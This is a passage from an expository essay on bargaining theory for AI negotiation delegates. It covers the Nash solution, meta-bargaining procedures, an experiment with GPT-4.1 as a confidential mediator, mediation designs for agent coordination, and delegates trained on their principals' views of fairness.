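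*The Nash bargaining solution is optimal* proves that the Nash solution is the only rule that is an equilibrium in every bargaining problem, meaning that neither party can gain by naming another rule when both name it. The proof covers rules that meet four conditions:

- They leave no possible gain unused.
- They do not depend on the units in which a party's utility is measured.
- They treat the parties alike when their positions are the same.
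- They respond in a particular way to the parties' attitudes to risk.

The third condition excludes most of the disagreement between Anna and Ben. A rule of this kind depends only on what each party could gain, not on who did the work or who got a lucky price. If Anna and Ben care only about money and any division is possible, every such rule gives them $500 each. The procedure also wouldn't help if they could name their own ideals. Anna's ideal would still give her $800 and Ben's would still give him $750 at every stage, because neither ideal depends on the outcomes that have been removed.

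In *A universal meta bargaining implementation of the Nash solution*, Trockel (2002) constructed a different procedure that allows any bargaining solution and any number of parties, and still leads to the Nash solution. But people who reject an equal split have little reason to accept a procedure that will impose one. The choice of procedure also affects the outcome. Naeve-Steinweg (1999) showed that van Damme's original procedure can waste some of the possible gains and proposed a modified one that keeps its conclusions. Other procedures of this type support the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, so two delegates could deadlock over which procedure to use.

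Both sides must adopt the same procedure, be bound by it and agree on what each outcome is worth to each of them. This last requirement can be exploited, because the Nash solution gives more to a party that seems to care more about an unfair division. *ultimatum game* cites a proof by Armstrong that no bargaining solution can always capture all the possible gains and also give people no reason to lie about their preferences.

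### Mediators

A mediator who knew both principals' true limits could find a deal whenever one existed. But those limits are hard to learn, because principals who expect the mediator to favour whoever has the stronger convictions have a reason to exaggerate theirs.

*LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* reports an experiment that avoided this problem by bringing in the mediator late. Pairs of people first negotiated the sale of a web domain. In half of the experiment, GPT-4.1 then interviewed each side in confidence and proposed a revised contract, which took effect only if both accepted. By then, revealing a deadline or another private interest could no longer get someone a worse price.

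Both sides accepted the new contract in 65 of 75 pairs. It left the price unchanged in 73 of the 75 and mainly added other terms, such as payment dates and help with transferring the domain. Participants with the mediator rated their final agreement 0.71 points fairer on a seven-point scale than those without, though some of the difference could come from the extra attention they received. The result suggests that people can come to see a deal as fairer without a change in price. But every pair had already reached a deal, so the experiment does not show whether a mediator can help deadlocked parties agree.

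Another system, the Habermas Machine, drafted statements for groups of people who disagreed, and participants preferred them to statements written by a human mediator. Agreeing on a statement is easier than agreeing on how to divide money, though, because nobody has to give any up.

A mediator could also act before the delegates meet. Madmon and Tennenholtz, in *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, argue for influencing which agents people deploy. One of their examples involves two companies choosing a format for their agents' messages. The companies earn 5 and 3 with one format and 3 and 5 with the other, but each loses 2 if they choose differently. Without coordination, one equilibrium has them choosing at random and earning less than 2 in total on average, instead of 8. A mediator could solve this in three ways:

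- **Restricting the options.** A platform could ban one of the formats. For Anna and Ben, it could ban delegates that are tougher than their principals. This works only if the platform controls which agents take part.
- **Promising payments.** The mediator could promise a company 8 if it uses the chosen format and the other does not. Both would then choose that format, and the mediator would never have to pay, but they must believe that it would.
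- **Tossing a coin.** The mediator could pick a format at random and tell both companies. Each would earn 4 on average, and neither would gain by ignoring the result.

A coin toss works less well when people care about the fairness of the final division. If Anna and Ben tossed a coin to choose between their ideals, either she would get $800 and he would get $200, or she would get $250 and he would get $750. In Birkeland and Tungodden's model, both would prefer this to no deal only if their β were below about 3.1, but a fixed compromise is possible up to 6.6. The result would also have to be binding, since the loser would often prefer no deal. People who consider a coin toss a fair way to decide might accept it more readily than the model predicts.

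### Recording what principals think as spectators

A designer could also have delegates learn from what their principals think is fair for strangers. This could lower the share of pairs with no possible deal from as much as 32 percent to about 6 percent, but only if both sides do it. If Anna's delegate uses her views on what is fair for strangers and Ben's always claims $750, about 18 percent of random pairs have no possible deal. If Ben's delegate uses his views on what is fair for strangers and Anna's always claims $800, the figure is about 13 percent.

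The side that uses impartial views also risks losing money to a side that doesn't. If Ben's delegate claims only $200 for him, Anna gains whether her own claim is sincere or not. Principals who know that their answers will guide a delegate can also slant them. For example, an employer who expects to be the party with the revenue in most disputes could give libertarian answers when asked about strangers. Stastny and colleagues caution that principals may not disclose their preferences honestly.

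Recording people's views on fairness before they know which side they will be on would make this harder, and both parties could agree to use only those records. But in Vienna, asking the fairness question before anyone knew who would win did not reduce failures. In Halko and Miettinen's experiment, people who had just been arbitrators chose divisions that were further apart when they could decide alone. Delegates that kept to the original record would not shift like this, although their principals might.
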